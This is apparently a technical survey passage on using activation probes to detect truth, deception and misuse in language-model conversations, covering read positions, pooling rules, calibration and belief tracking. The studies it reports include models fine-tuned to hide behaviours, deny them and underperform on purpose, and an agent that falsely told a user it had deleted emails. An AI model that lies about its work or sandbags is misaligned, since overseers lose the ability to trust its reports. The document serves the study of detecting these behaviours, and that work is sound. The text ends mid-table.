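Orgad and colleagues looked for the part of a reply that decides whether it is correct. They define the exact answer tokens as those that would change the reply's correctness if someone altered them. In a sentence that calls Hartford the capital of Connecticut and goes on to describe the city, the exact answer is "Hartford". They trained a separate probe at each position and obtained these AUROCs:

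| Model and task | End of question | Last generated token | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, pronouns | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, pronouns | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, maths | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

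The exact answer was the best position to read the probe in all six comparisons, though by only 0.02 for Llama on trivia. The token right after the answer worked about as well.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, give a possible reason. They showed Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers, followed by a request to rate its confidence. They then added a vector for high or low confidence to the activation at a single token. This changed the rating when the token was the line break directly after the answer, but not when it was the token before the answer, the first answer token or the token after the line break. Swapping the line break's activation between a high-confidence question and a low-confidence one also moved the rating in the expected direction. The model had therefore evaluated its answer by the time the answer ended,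 before it reached the request to rate it. The answers were only a few words long, and the model stored its confidence in them, which may differ from whether they were true.

The drawback is that someone has to find the claim. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to extract the exact answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses the end of the first generated sentence as an approximation, which takes less computation. This works in turn 3, where the claim comes first, but it would fail in a reply that opened with "That's a reasonable thought." Reading only at the full stop after "air" also misses the concession, which might be the first sign that the model is giving in.

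### The end of the turn, and what small talk does to it

The end-of-turn token is easy to find and is the same in every turn, and the model has processed the whole reply by then. But the activation there may not represent the claim the researcher is studying. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* reports that activations at the last generated token are often corrupted when a reply drifts or repeats itself. In turn 3, the concession comes between the claim about sound and the end of the turn.

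Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested how much a short distance from the claim matters. They used 5,202 true and false statements on six topics, including negated sentences, with most statements taken from earlier truth-probe studies. They placed each statement in three short conversation formats that ended with the assistant's true or false claim, and made longer versions in which small talk followed the claim. The models were Llama-3-8b-Instruct and Ministral-8b-Instruct-2410. They wrote the assistant's replies in advance, so the text was not on-policy. They use "lie" to mean any false statement.

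One study always read the activation at the last token of the whole input. For each topic, it trained a linear probe on the other topics and tested it on the omitted one in another format. Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations but very poorly to the longer ones. Training on one of the short conversation formats didn't help, so the failure wasn't simply due to the step from statements to dialogue. Bürger and colleagues' method, which separates the general truth direction from the one that depends on negation, also transferred poorly to the longer conversations.

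Ichmoukhamedov and Martens then ended every conversation, in both training and testing, with the same request for the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly for all three formats, but transfer among some of the short ones got slightly worse. The added words were the same after true and false claims, so they couldn't reveal the label. The models must still have had access to whether the earlier claim was true, even though the probe could no longer detect this at the end of the small talk.

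Asking the model to count the letters in the conversation, as a control, also improved transfer, but by less. Part of the benefit therefore comes from standardising the read position. When every input ends in the same words, the probe reads activations that serve the same next step in training and testing. The rest seems to depend on asking about truth. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suggest that small talk weakens the last token's attention to the lie and that asking about truth restores it. But they didn't measure attention, and counting letters also requires the model to look back at the conversation, so the control doesn't cleanly separate the two causes.

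Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction changed when they asked the model about single statements, but the change also depended on how the prompt ended. When they left out the closing "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for plain statements. The final activation may reflect the changed direction only when the model is about to give a verdict.

The result for long conversations concerns only the probe's direction. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations by subtracting the average for each format and topic from every activation in that group. This removes any constant shift, and shrinking all the centred scores equally would not change their signs, so neither change alone can explain the failure. The centring also means that the experiment provides no usable threshold. To centre turn 3 in the same way, a researcher would need many true and false claims on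 that topic in that format, which a single conversation doesn't supply. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens acknowledge that a practical detector would have to infer the right centre or learn a separate constant for each format.

### Reading the answer to "Did you lie?"

An added question can also specify which reply the model should judge. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a probe on the activation at the model's yes or no answer to the added question. For the training data, they asked models which country a famous city is in, with system prompts telling them to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and discarded honest runs in which it falsely confessed. The remaining honest runs and the runs in which a model denied its lie all ended in "No", so the answer alone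 couldn't identify every lie.

Cooney and colleagues tested the follow-up probe on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The main test used about 5,000 trivia answers given under 64 honest and 64 lie-inducing system prompts. Half of the lie-inducing prompts told the model to maintain its lie when challenged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, and chance level is 0.5. The follow-up probe had a median of 0.82, with a range from 0.68 to 0.93. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, averaged over the reply, had a median of 0.84, so the extra question gave no general advantage on prompted lies. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe did much worse, scoring 0.68 while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.95.

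Prompted lies are an imperfect test, because an instruction to play a role might change what the model takes to be true. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 "model organisms", models with a known hidden behaviour, from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some treated the user as female, for example, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately made mistakes on maths questions in English. The models discussed these behaviours in their written reasoning and denied them in their visible answers.

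To check that the models held the hidden beliefs, Cooney and colleagues kept only runs whose reasoning showed clear signs of them. The training transcripts contained such reasoning, so a model might only have learned to reproduce it. They therefore also tested whether the beliefs affected unfamiliar tasks. For instance, translating a first-person sentence into French can require choosing the speaker's grammatical gender. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 used the gender they had been trained to assume in 60% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. These checks give better evidence of a belief than one false answer does, but they favour models whose beliefs appear in their reasoning.

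On these models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe and from 0.85 to 0.52 for the probe averaged over the reply. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning they ranked lies and honest answers about equally well, so the follow-up probe's higher accuracy seems to come from a threshold that carried over better. A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the way Cooney and colleagues had selected the runs helped it.

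Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the hidden belief about gender through an instruction instead of fine-tuning. The follow-up probe then scored 0.85, while the reply-averaged probe stayed at chance. Fine-tuning therefore probably caused the follow-up probe's decline. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents carrying out long tasks with software tools. After each action, they added a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied "Yes." and "No." as alternative answers, scored each with a probe and took the difference. Unlike a single reading, the difference removes any shift that affects both answers equally.

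Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe, a small neural network that reads several layers and all the tokens of the added exchange, detected actions towards a hidden side task with an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments. It also separated true from false denials of a hidden goal with an AUROC of 0.995 when the visible text had the same structure. These results are much better than Cooney and colleagues', but Hollinsworth and colleagues also used far more varied training data and a more powerful probe, so the added question can't explain all of the improvement.

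### What an added question can change

An added question may alter the state it is meant to measure. Asking "Did you lie?" introduces suspicion into a conversation that may have contained none, and the activation at the answer partly reflects the model's response to being challenged. Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because the confidence their model reported came largely from information already stored beside its earlier answer. But they didn't ask their model about lying, and a model may compute part of its response to that question only after reading it.

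The effect also depends on the question's wording and on the model, so a researcher can't assume that a question tested on one model will help with another. When Cooney and colleagues trained probes on "Were you being honest with that response?" or "Was the answer you just gave truthful?", the median balanced accuracy was 0.79 for each, close to the 0.82 for the original question about lying. But on DeepSeek-V3.2 the two scored 0.73 and 0.78, against 0.87 for the original. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) added "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" before scoring a reply. This helped detectors for Llama models on two of three datasets but reduced AUROC for Qwen models.

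The question also has to be about the right part of the conversation. If the question is whether the whole conversation contains a lie, the correct answer stays "yes" after the first lie, even if the model later corrects itself, so the score could stay high without any new dishonesty. A general question can also cause false alarms in long transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" in their longer environments. In turn 3, the question should be about only the latest reply, and preferably only the claim about sound, since the concession is a separate statement.

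The model's own answer is not a reliable substitute for the probe either. Llama 3.3 70B, without any special training, falsely confessed to behaviours such as inventing citations on 7 or 8 of 40 questions per behaviour, while two Qwen models did so on at most one. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, also found the opposite error, in which models sometimes repeated their lies when asked in a chat. Detection improved when a model received the conversation as a transcript and judged whether "the assistant" had lied. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character, and a probe read at its answer may fail for the same reason. Using a transcript avoids some of this problem, but it measures how the model judges the transcript, which may differ from its state during the conversation.

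Whatever its wording, researchers must add the question to a copy of the conversation. If they inserted "Did you lie?" after turn 3 of the original, the question and answer would become part of the context for turn 4. This could change what the model says next in a live conversation, and it would change the activations on later words even in a replay, where those words are fixed. Probing after every turn of a six-turn conversation therefore takes six copies, each ending after a different turn and followed by the question. The model can reuse its computation for the shared text, so each copy requires little computation beyond that for the question and its answer.

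### Choosing a position

The end of a user's claim is the natural place to read the probe when studying how the model represents that claim. The token before the answer is better for predicting whether the model will hold its position, as long as the researcher doesn't use the score to judge the reply itself. To judge a particular statement in the reply, the researcher should read the probe where that statement ends. Reading every token makes more sense when the evidence is spread across the reply, as it may be in a deceptive explanation built from true sentences. The end-of-turn token suits replies that all end similarly, if the probe was trained on such endings. A follow-up question is most useful for testing whether the model represents its latest reply as honest, and the contrast between "Yes" and "No" makes scores from different turns easier to compare.

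None of these positions by itself keeps the claim constant over a conversation. To track the probe's score on a claim about the speed of sound from turn 1 to turn 6, a researcher could add "Sound travels faster in water than in air." to a copy of the conversation after each turn and read the probe at the full stop. The added sentence isn't the model's own claim, and the growing context can still shift the score. But because the wording and final token stay the same, a change in score between turns can't come from the model having made a different claim.

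## Combining token scores into one score for a turn or a conversation

A probe gives one score when read at the end of a claim, but several hundred when read at every token of a reply. Plotting the turn as a single point requires a pooling rule to combine these scores. The choice of rule matters little for a one-sentence answer, but in a long text, one rule can miss a lie altogether and another can flag almost every honest reply.

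### The pooling rules

Suppose a text has n tokens with probe scores s_1, s_2, ..., s_n, and call the pooled score S. The mean is the simplest rule:

S = (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_n)/n

With a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same number as averaging the activations and scoring the result. Averaging the tokens' probabilities gives a different result. For example, if nine tokens score +2 and one scores -40, the mean score is -2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10, but the mean of the ten probabilities is 0.79.

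The maximum keeps only the highest score:

S = max(s_1, s_2, ..., s_n)

With a deception probe, the maximum is the score of the token that looks most dishonest. A truth probe gives high scores to true claims, so finding a falsehood requires the minimum instead. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that taking a maximum strengthens signals that are active in only a few tokens, but is more sensitive to outliers than taking a mean.

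An exponential moving average, or EMA, smooths the scores first. It starts from e_0 = 0 and computes

e_j = α·s_j + (1 - α)·e_(j-1)

at each token. The pooled score is the highest e_j. The constant α lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the current token has half the weight, the previous one a quarter and the one before that an eighth, so the average reflects only the last few tokens.

The maximum of rolling means averages every stretch of k consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

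S = max over t of (s_(t-k+1) + ... + s_t)/k

A single stray token has little effect on the average score over a window of k tokens, while a suspicious phrase of at least k tokens can fill the window and have its full effect. If the window is much longer than the phrase, ordinary tokens lower the average.

Attention weighting learns which tokens to count. The probe has a second list of weights, q, which it applies to each activation h_j:

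a_j = exp(q·h_j)/(exp(q·h_1) + ... + exp(q·h_n))

S = a_1·s_1 + a_2·s_2 + ... + a_n·s_n

The shares a_j add up to 1, so S is a weighted average. Attention probes often have several heads, each a pair of weight lists, and add up the heads' results.

The rules give very different results for the same token scores. In the example below, tokens in a lie score +4 and all other tokens score -1, except in the last column, which has no lie but has one stray token at +4. For the attention rule, q·h is 3 higher at the tokens that score +4 than at the others.

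| Rule | 20-token lie in 200 tokens | 20-token lie in 20,000 tokens | One stray token in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | -0.5 | -0.995 | -1.0 |
| Maximum | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| EMA (α = 0.5), then maximum | +4 | +4 | +1.5 |
| Maximum of rolling means (k = 10) | +4 | +4 | -0.5 |
| Attention | +2.5 | -0.9 | -1.0 |

### Dilution

The mean fails on the long text because the lie is such a small part of it. The lie's 20 tokens, at +4 each, contribute 80, and the other 19,980, at -1 each, contribute -19,980. The mean is therefore -0.995, almost the same as the -1 that an entirely honest text would score. With these token scores and a threshold of 0, the mean detects a lie only if the lie makes up more than a fifth of the text.

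Attention delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. Each token of the lie has about 20 times (e^3) the weight of an ordinary token, so the lie gets 69% of the total weight in the short text but 2% in the long one. To keep half the weight among 20,000 tokens, each token of the lie would need about 1,000 times the ordinary weight. Nothing in training on short texts would make a probe that selective.

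Dilution also affects short texts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. Their attention probe scored a request for instructions on harassing people lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. In another prompt, the word "jammer" had the highest token score, but the probe put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as harmless.

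Chat template tokens also affect a mean over all tokens. When Bajwa and Poesio prepared McKenzie and colleagues' training data, these tokens made up 53% of a typical example. They were identical in both classes, so Bajwa and Poesio removed them before pooling. In a conversation, a mean that includes them partly reflects the number of messages.

A mean can also make a change in reply length look like a change of belief. In the conversation about the speed of sound, the model opens a 400-token speech in turn 4 with the false sentence "Sound travels faster in air than in water." In turn 6, that sentence is its whole answer. Suppose the sentence's ten tokens each have a truth score of -3 in both turns, and the other 390 tokens in turn 4 each score +1. Turn 4 then scores +0.9 and turn 6 scores -3.

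### Accumulating false alarms

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because every added token is another chance of a high score by accident. If a deception probe flags 1% of honest turns and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T turns is

1 - 0.99^T

which is about 15% for 16 turns and 39% for 50. Turns in a real conversation share a topic and a speaker, so they aren't independent. If the false alarms all fell in the same few conversations, the rate over 50 turns could be as low as 1%. If no conversation had more than one, it would be 50%.

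If false alarms on different turns are independent, keeping the false-alarm rate for a whole 50-turn conversation at 1% requires a rate of 0.02% per turn. A researcher would need about 50,000 honest turns to observe ten false alarms at that rate, far more than most test sets contain.

The same thing happens within a turn. If the token scores of honest replies were independent and normally distributed with a mean of -1 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score would average about +1.7 in a reply of 200 tokens and about +3.0 in one of 20,000. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so the real increase is probably slower, but longer replies will still tend to have higher maxima without being any less honest. A maximum over the whole conversation so far also can never fall. If the speech in turn 4 produced a high deception score, the maximum would stay at least that high in turns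 5 and 6, whatever the model said.

### Comparisons on short texts

No rule is consistently best on ordinary prompts. McKenzie and colleagues trained six kinds of probe to detect high-stakes cases, using short synthetic prompts and activations from Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical dialogues and conversations with a chat assistant. The best rules were attention, the mean and a "softmax" rule that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. The last token did poorly throughout. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means came close to the best rules only on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because single words revealed the stakes there. Even the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%.

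The ranking of methods can change for a false claim, which usually occupies only a few tokens. Averaging diluted the evidence in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy replies, but an attention probe stayed competitive with their last-token probes because it learned which tokens to weight heavily. In one reply, it gave 38% of its weight to the single token that echoed the user's false answer. Averaging worked better for deception, where logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.722 with the mean and 0.571 with the last token over two test sets combined.

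Changing the rule for combining scores after training also hurts performance. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the last-token directions did worse in every comparison when scored by the maximum token score, which picks out the tokens where a probe makes its largest errors.

### Pooling over nearly a million tokens

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the main test of pooling on long inputs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes detect cyber misuse, meaning requests for help with an attack on computer systems, rather than truth or deception. They use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, taken only over the user's input.

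Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes almost entirely on short prompts. They made long prompts by combining a short request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. They built the attacks similarly, placing the malicious request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts, so except for the one probe trained on long data, the results measure how well both the probe and its threshold generalize to long prompts.

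| Probe and pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, EMA then maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, pooled by maxima | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within rolling windows, then maximum | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
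| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

All six probes missed between 8% and 14% of short attacks, so large differences between them appear only on long prompts. The mean and attention probes almost never flagged a harmless long prompt, but they also missed most of the long attacks. The fourth probe has the same training as the attention probe, but when it scores a prompt, each head contributes its highest token value instead of a weighted average. It caught every long attack but flagged almost half of the harmless long prompts, compared with only 1.88% of ordinary short prompts.

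The fifth probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average in each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score. Irrelevant code outside a window can't lower that window's average, and a single odd token affects the score less than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mainly because the activations for up to a million tokens per prompt didn't fit in the accelerators' memory.

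Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison. Kramár and colleagues tuned their training procedure for larger probes, and on other datasets their linear probe did much worse than an ordinary logistic regression, so a better linear probe might have missed fewer attacks. The error rates also depend on how heavily the team weighted each kind of error. When they cut the weight on misses to one-fifth of its original value in choosing the threshold and the best of 100 training runs, the fifth probe's miss rate on long attacks rose from 3.03% to 9.96%, and the share of harmless prompts it flagged fell from 1.23% to 0.37%.

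Their multi-turn tests are closer to a conversation in which a user gradually overcomes a model's refusals. In these synthetic dialogues, the user starts with harmless questions and becomes openly malicious over several turns. In a matching set, the user discusses security without becoming malicious. The linear mean probe missed 63.32% of the malicious conversations. The EMA rule missed only 5.41% but flagged 75.41% of the harmless ones. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% and flagged 11.48%. Training on long prompts didn't help much here, with 29.34% missed and 4.92% flagged. The rules that detect a short request among unrelated code are therefore less successful when the evidence builds up over an exchange.

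### From misuse probes to truth probes

The arithmetic of dilution and accumulation also applies to truth and deception probes, because it doesn't depend on what the token scores measure. The error rates of probes for malicious prompts don't carry over, because an attack hidden in code is a self-contained request, whereas the truth of "It's faster there" depends on earlier sentences. A prompt is also malicious if any part of it is, so the maximum token score suits that task, but a turn with nine true claims and one false one has no single truth value. A researcher must therefore first decide whether the score should detect any falsehood in the turn or assess one particular claim.

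For the first question, the natural rule is to take the minimum of a truth probe's scores, but the lowest score may fall on a word that doesn't complete a claim. Taking the minimum over only the tokens that end claims leaves perhaps ten scores in a long reply instead of several hundred, so there are far fewer chances for an extreme score to occur by accident. The second question doesn't require pooling across claims.

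Training a truth probe on whole conversations is also feasible at ordinary lengths, because the activations take little storage. An activation of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes at the usual precision, so storing one layer for a conversation of 5,000 tokens takes about 41 megabytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for a million tokens. Getting reliable labels for claims made late in a conversation is harder.

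### Deception in long agent runs

An experiment with AI agents shows how the maximum works with a deception probe. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, and put them under pressure to misreport what they had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota before deleting any emails, then told the user that it had deleted all the eligible threads. The nine agents' runs averaged 16 turns, and a false report like this may be one sentence at the end.

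Zhang and colleagues' probes follow Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues' *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (2026), which uses indicator probes to monitor misaligned reasoning. Each indicator probe targets one sign of misbehaviour, so several of them replace a general deception probe. Zhang and colleagues trained one for falsification (an explicit claim that contradicts the record), one for concealment of a known problem and one for equivocation about it. A language model supplied the labels by comparing each report with the record of the run.

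The finished runs were replayed through GLM-4.7-Flash, and each run was given the highest score of any token in the agent's own messages. On runs by Gemini models, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. Since GLM didn't write these messages, the score doesn't directly measure what Gemini represented when it made a false claim.

The detection rates look much worse than the AUROC. With a threshold that 1% of neutral turns exceed, the probe caught 7 of the 37 runs containing falsification (18.9%). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. The false alarm rate is per turn, but the detection rate is per run, and a run counts as detected if any token in it crosses the threshold, even one in an honest turn. If turns were independent, at the 1% setting the probe would also flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs, which would make it almost useless for telling them from deceptive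 ones.

The AUROC implies that the probe is better than that. At the 1% setting, the probe misses 81% of the falsifying runs, and any honest run that sets off an alarm scores higher than all of those. If 15% of honest runs did so, at least 12% of the pairs would be in the wrong order, and the AUROC couldn't exceed 0.88. An AUROC of 0.979 on the same run scores means that at most 2.6% of honest runs set off false alarms. The alarms may cluster in a few runs, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold may have scored higher than those in the test. A false alarm rate per run would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

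Counting an alarm from any of several probes amounts to taking another maximum, this time across probes. When the three probes were combined this way, the AUROC fell to 0.943 and detection at the 5% setting fell from 100% to 74.4%. This comparison had only two more positive runs, so it provides little evidence about concealment or equivocation. But each extra probe gives every turn another chance of a false alarm, so keeping the overall false-alarm rate constant requires stricter thresholds.

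### When the token scores themselves fail

No pooling rule can correct a probe that scores tokens in the wrong direction. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained deception probes on individual tokens and averaged over the reply in testing. In their study, "depth" means the layer they read and "sparsity" means a way of rewriting activations, so neither term describes how rare lies are in a text.

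In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, probing a deeper layer helped with one kind of lie but not another. On a game in which the model had to convince a user of something false about itself, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.76 at a layer a fifth of the way through the model and 0.84 at one about two thirds of the way through. On multiple-choice questions where a harmful context led the model to give answers it had previously rejected, the AUROC fell from 0.64 at the earlier layer to 0.31 at the later one, which is below chance and means the ranking was reversed.

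For the sparsity test, Moustafa and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each activation into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero. They hoped deception would stand out more clearly among these features. In Gemma-2-27B, the AUROC of logistic regression stayed at 0.67 on the persuasion game and fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.31, when a model denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. Using sparse features did not make up for the difference between the training and test data.

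The probes failed most clearly on denials of hazardous knowledge. In Mistral, five kinds of probe that averaged over the reply had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the ranking was reversed, and averaging more tokens would only make the reversal more stable. A probe trained on part of the same dataset and applied to an added question about deception reached 0.94 or more, so the activations contained information that separated denials from admissions. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of a direct fabrication is inverted compared with its representation of these denials. A more modest explanation is that the probes responded to some other difference between a denial and an admission, such as the cautious tone of a refusal.

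### Calibrating the pooled score

Selecting or averaging calibrated token scores produces a score that is no longer calibrated. In the earlier example, the token scores of honest replies average -1 with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the highest score exceeds +2.5 is about 5% in an honest reply of 200 tokens and 99% in one of 20,000. A highest score just above +2.5 is therefore fairly strong evidence of deception in the short reply and practically none in the long one. To hold false alarms at 1%, the threshold would have to rise from about +2.9 for the short reply to +3.9 for the long one.

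With the mean, the threshold should instead fall as texts get longer, because averages of more tokens vary less. Honest replies of 200 tokens would have means within about 0.07 of -1 in most cases. A 20-token lie raises the mean to -0.5, which is below a threshold of 0 but would be easy to catch with a threshold set for that length. At 20,000 tokens, the same lie raises the mean by only 0.005, less than the normal variation between honest texts, so no threshold can reliably catch it, even one set for that length. Real replies also differ in topic and style, so their means would vary much more than in this model.

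Kramár and colleagues' results may combine the two problems. False alarms rose from 1.88% on short prompts to 43.97% on long ones. This might be largely because the threshold no longer suited the scores, or the probe might no longer have separated attacks from harmless prompts. Error rates at one threshold can't distinguish these possibilities, but an AUROC for the long prompts alone could. McKenzie and colleagues found poor calibration even on short texts. An output of 0.5 was not a reliable sign of uncertainty, so they passed the prompts with scores closest to the median to a classifier that needs more compute.

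The most direct correction is to collect labelled turns, group them by length and fit a separate slope and constant to the pooled scores in each group. With too few turns for that, a single formula can include the length n:

p = 1/(1 + e^(-(a·S + c + d·ln n)))

For a deception probe pooled by the maximum, d should usually be negative, because the same score is weaker evidence of deception in a longer text. The labelled turns must be scored with the same pooling rule and read positions as the final measurement. Their length must also vary independently of their position in the conversation. Context can shift or rescale the token scores before pooling, and a single length term can't separate that effect from the effect of length on the pooled score.

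A turn's score should still depend partly on its length. If a model makes ten claims and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is about 40%. A calibrated probability that a turn contains a false claim should therefore rise with the number of claims in it, unlike the probability that one particular claim is false.

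## Building a belief trajectory from turn scores

Researchers build two kinds of trajectory from turn scores. For a running series, they score whatever the model says in each turn. For a fixed-question series, after every turn they ask the same questions in a copy of the conversation and score the answers. A running series needs only one replay, but its subject changes whenever the model makes a different claim, while the subject of a fixed-question series stays the same.

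In the conversation about the speed of sound, the two kinds of series can move in opposite directions, even with a perfect probe. If the model represents the right answer throughout, the running series falls between turn 1 and turn 6 because the model's claim has reversed, while the fixed-question series stays flat. If the user's arguments instead change what the model represents as true, its claim in turn 6 agrees with its representation, so the running series ends high while the fixed-question series falls.

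### Scoring whatever the model says

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) tracks scores from three probes through conversations in which one party tries to persuade another. Each probe scores how far the persuadee has moved toward agreeing. With a trained persuader, all three scores rose from about -1 to about +0.7 by the middle of the conversation. Training rewarded the persuader for raising such scores, so the rise alone is weak evidence of persuasion. Scores in conversations that ended in acceptance separated from the others within two to three turns, which is more informative. But a persuadee who is about to accept probably also writes friendlier replies, and a probe could detect that friendliness from the wording.

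Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested what happens to a series of turn scores when the claim doesn't change. He labelled a model's first answers to 200 trivia questions as right or wrong and trained a probe on the last-layer activations, averaged over each answer. He froze the probe and applied it to the second answers the model gave after the user had asked again, agreed, argued for a wrong answer or supplied the right one.

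When the user just repeated the question, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong both times in 81 cases, yet the probability the probe assigned to the answer being right rose by 0.38 on average. For the 67 answers that the model repeated word for word, it rose by 0.40. Neither the claim nor its truth had changed, so the repetition and the longer context must have raised the score. The probe also became less accurate after the user argued for a wrong answer. On held-out questions, its AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649 and its ECE rose from 0.118 to 0.260.

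### Why a later view needs new text

To test whether the model's representation of a claim from turn 1 has changed by the end of turn 6, a researcher has to repeat the claim, or ask about it, after turn 6. Rescoring the model's original sentence would give exactly the same score, because causal attention prevents later tokens from affecting activations at earlier ones. Any change can appear only in activations at later tokens.

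Other researchers use the same approach without probes. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model secretly selects an item, and after each turn the researchers ask it in an isolated copy of the dialogue which item it selected. They compute a drift rate, the number of times the selection changes divided by the number of turns. *BayesBench* (2026) similarly adds a multiple-choice question after each new piece of evidence and leaves it out of the continuing conversation. Both infer the model's belief from the probabilities of its possible answers. This measures what the model would say, so a probe is useful only if it can add information beyond those answers.

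### Asking the same questions after every turn

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, developed the version that uses activations, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Write yes-no questions about the topic of the conversation, with "Yes" the factual answer to half of them. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write questions and then rewrite them so that the opposite answer was true, and removed ambiguous ones by hand.
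2. Write a second set of balanced questions that the conversation shouldn't affect, such as questions about basic science. These are the baseline.
3. Train a probe on other questions of the baseline kind, keeping the baseline questions themselves out of the training data.
4. Copy the conversation after each turn, add one question as a user message and supply "Yes" as the reply. Record the probe score at the answer token, then do the same with "No". Scores from an empty conversation provide the starting point, turn 0.
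5. Subtract the score of the non-factual answer from that of the factual answer, and add up the differences.

The result is the factuality margin after turn t:

M_t = Σ [s_t(question, factual answer) - s_t(question, non-factual answer)]

Dividing the margin by the number of questions makes question sets of different sizes comparable. Because the researcher supplies both answers, the margin doesn't depend on which one the model would choose. Any shift common to both answers cancels out, as it does in the difference that Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

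Using equal numbers of questions whose factual answers are "Yes" and "No" removes another error. Suppose that after several turns of agreeing with the user, every "Yes" scores 1 point higher. The margin rises by 1 on questions whose factual answer is "Yes" and falls by 1 on the others, so the average doesn't change. In an unbalanced set, the same shift toward "Yes" would look like a change in what the model represents as true.

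With 20 topic questions and 20 baseline questions, a six-turn conversation requires 560 short additions: 40 questions with two answers each at seven points.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may change the model's representations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured this effect in *Don't Ask*, using probes for four affective states, such as wellbeing and focus, rather than probes for truth. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models and, after every reply, asked the model to rate its state. They compared the probe score at the start of the model's answer with the score at the start of its reply to the user's actual next message. These scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the previous reply had just as large an effect.

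The added question did more than shift every score by the same amount. Scores from the start of successive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, while scores after the rating question and scores after the actual next message had a correlation of only 0.12. A constant shift can't change a correlation, and it wouldn't have affected a fixed-question series. Truth probes may behave differently, but it is safest to read a fixed-question series as a measure of how the model responds to these questions at each point.

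### Comparing topic and baseline margins

The table gives invented margins for each question in two versions of the speed-of-sound conversation. The baseline is stable in version A and falls in version B.

| Average margin | Turn 0 | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: speed of sound | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | -0.9 | -1.7 |
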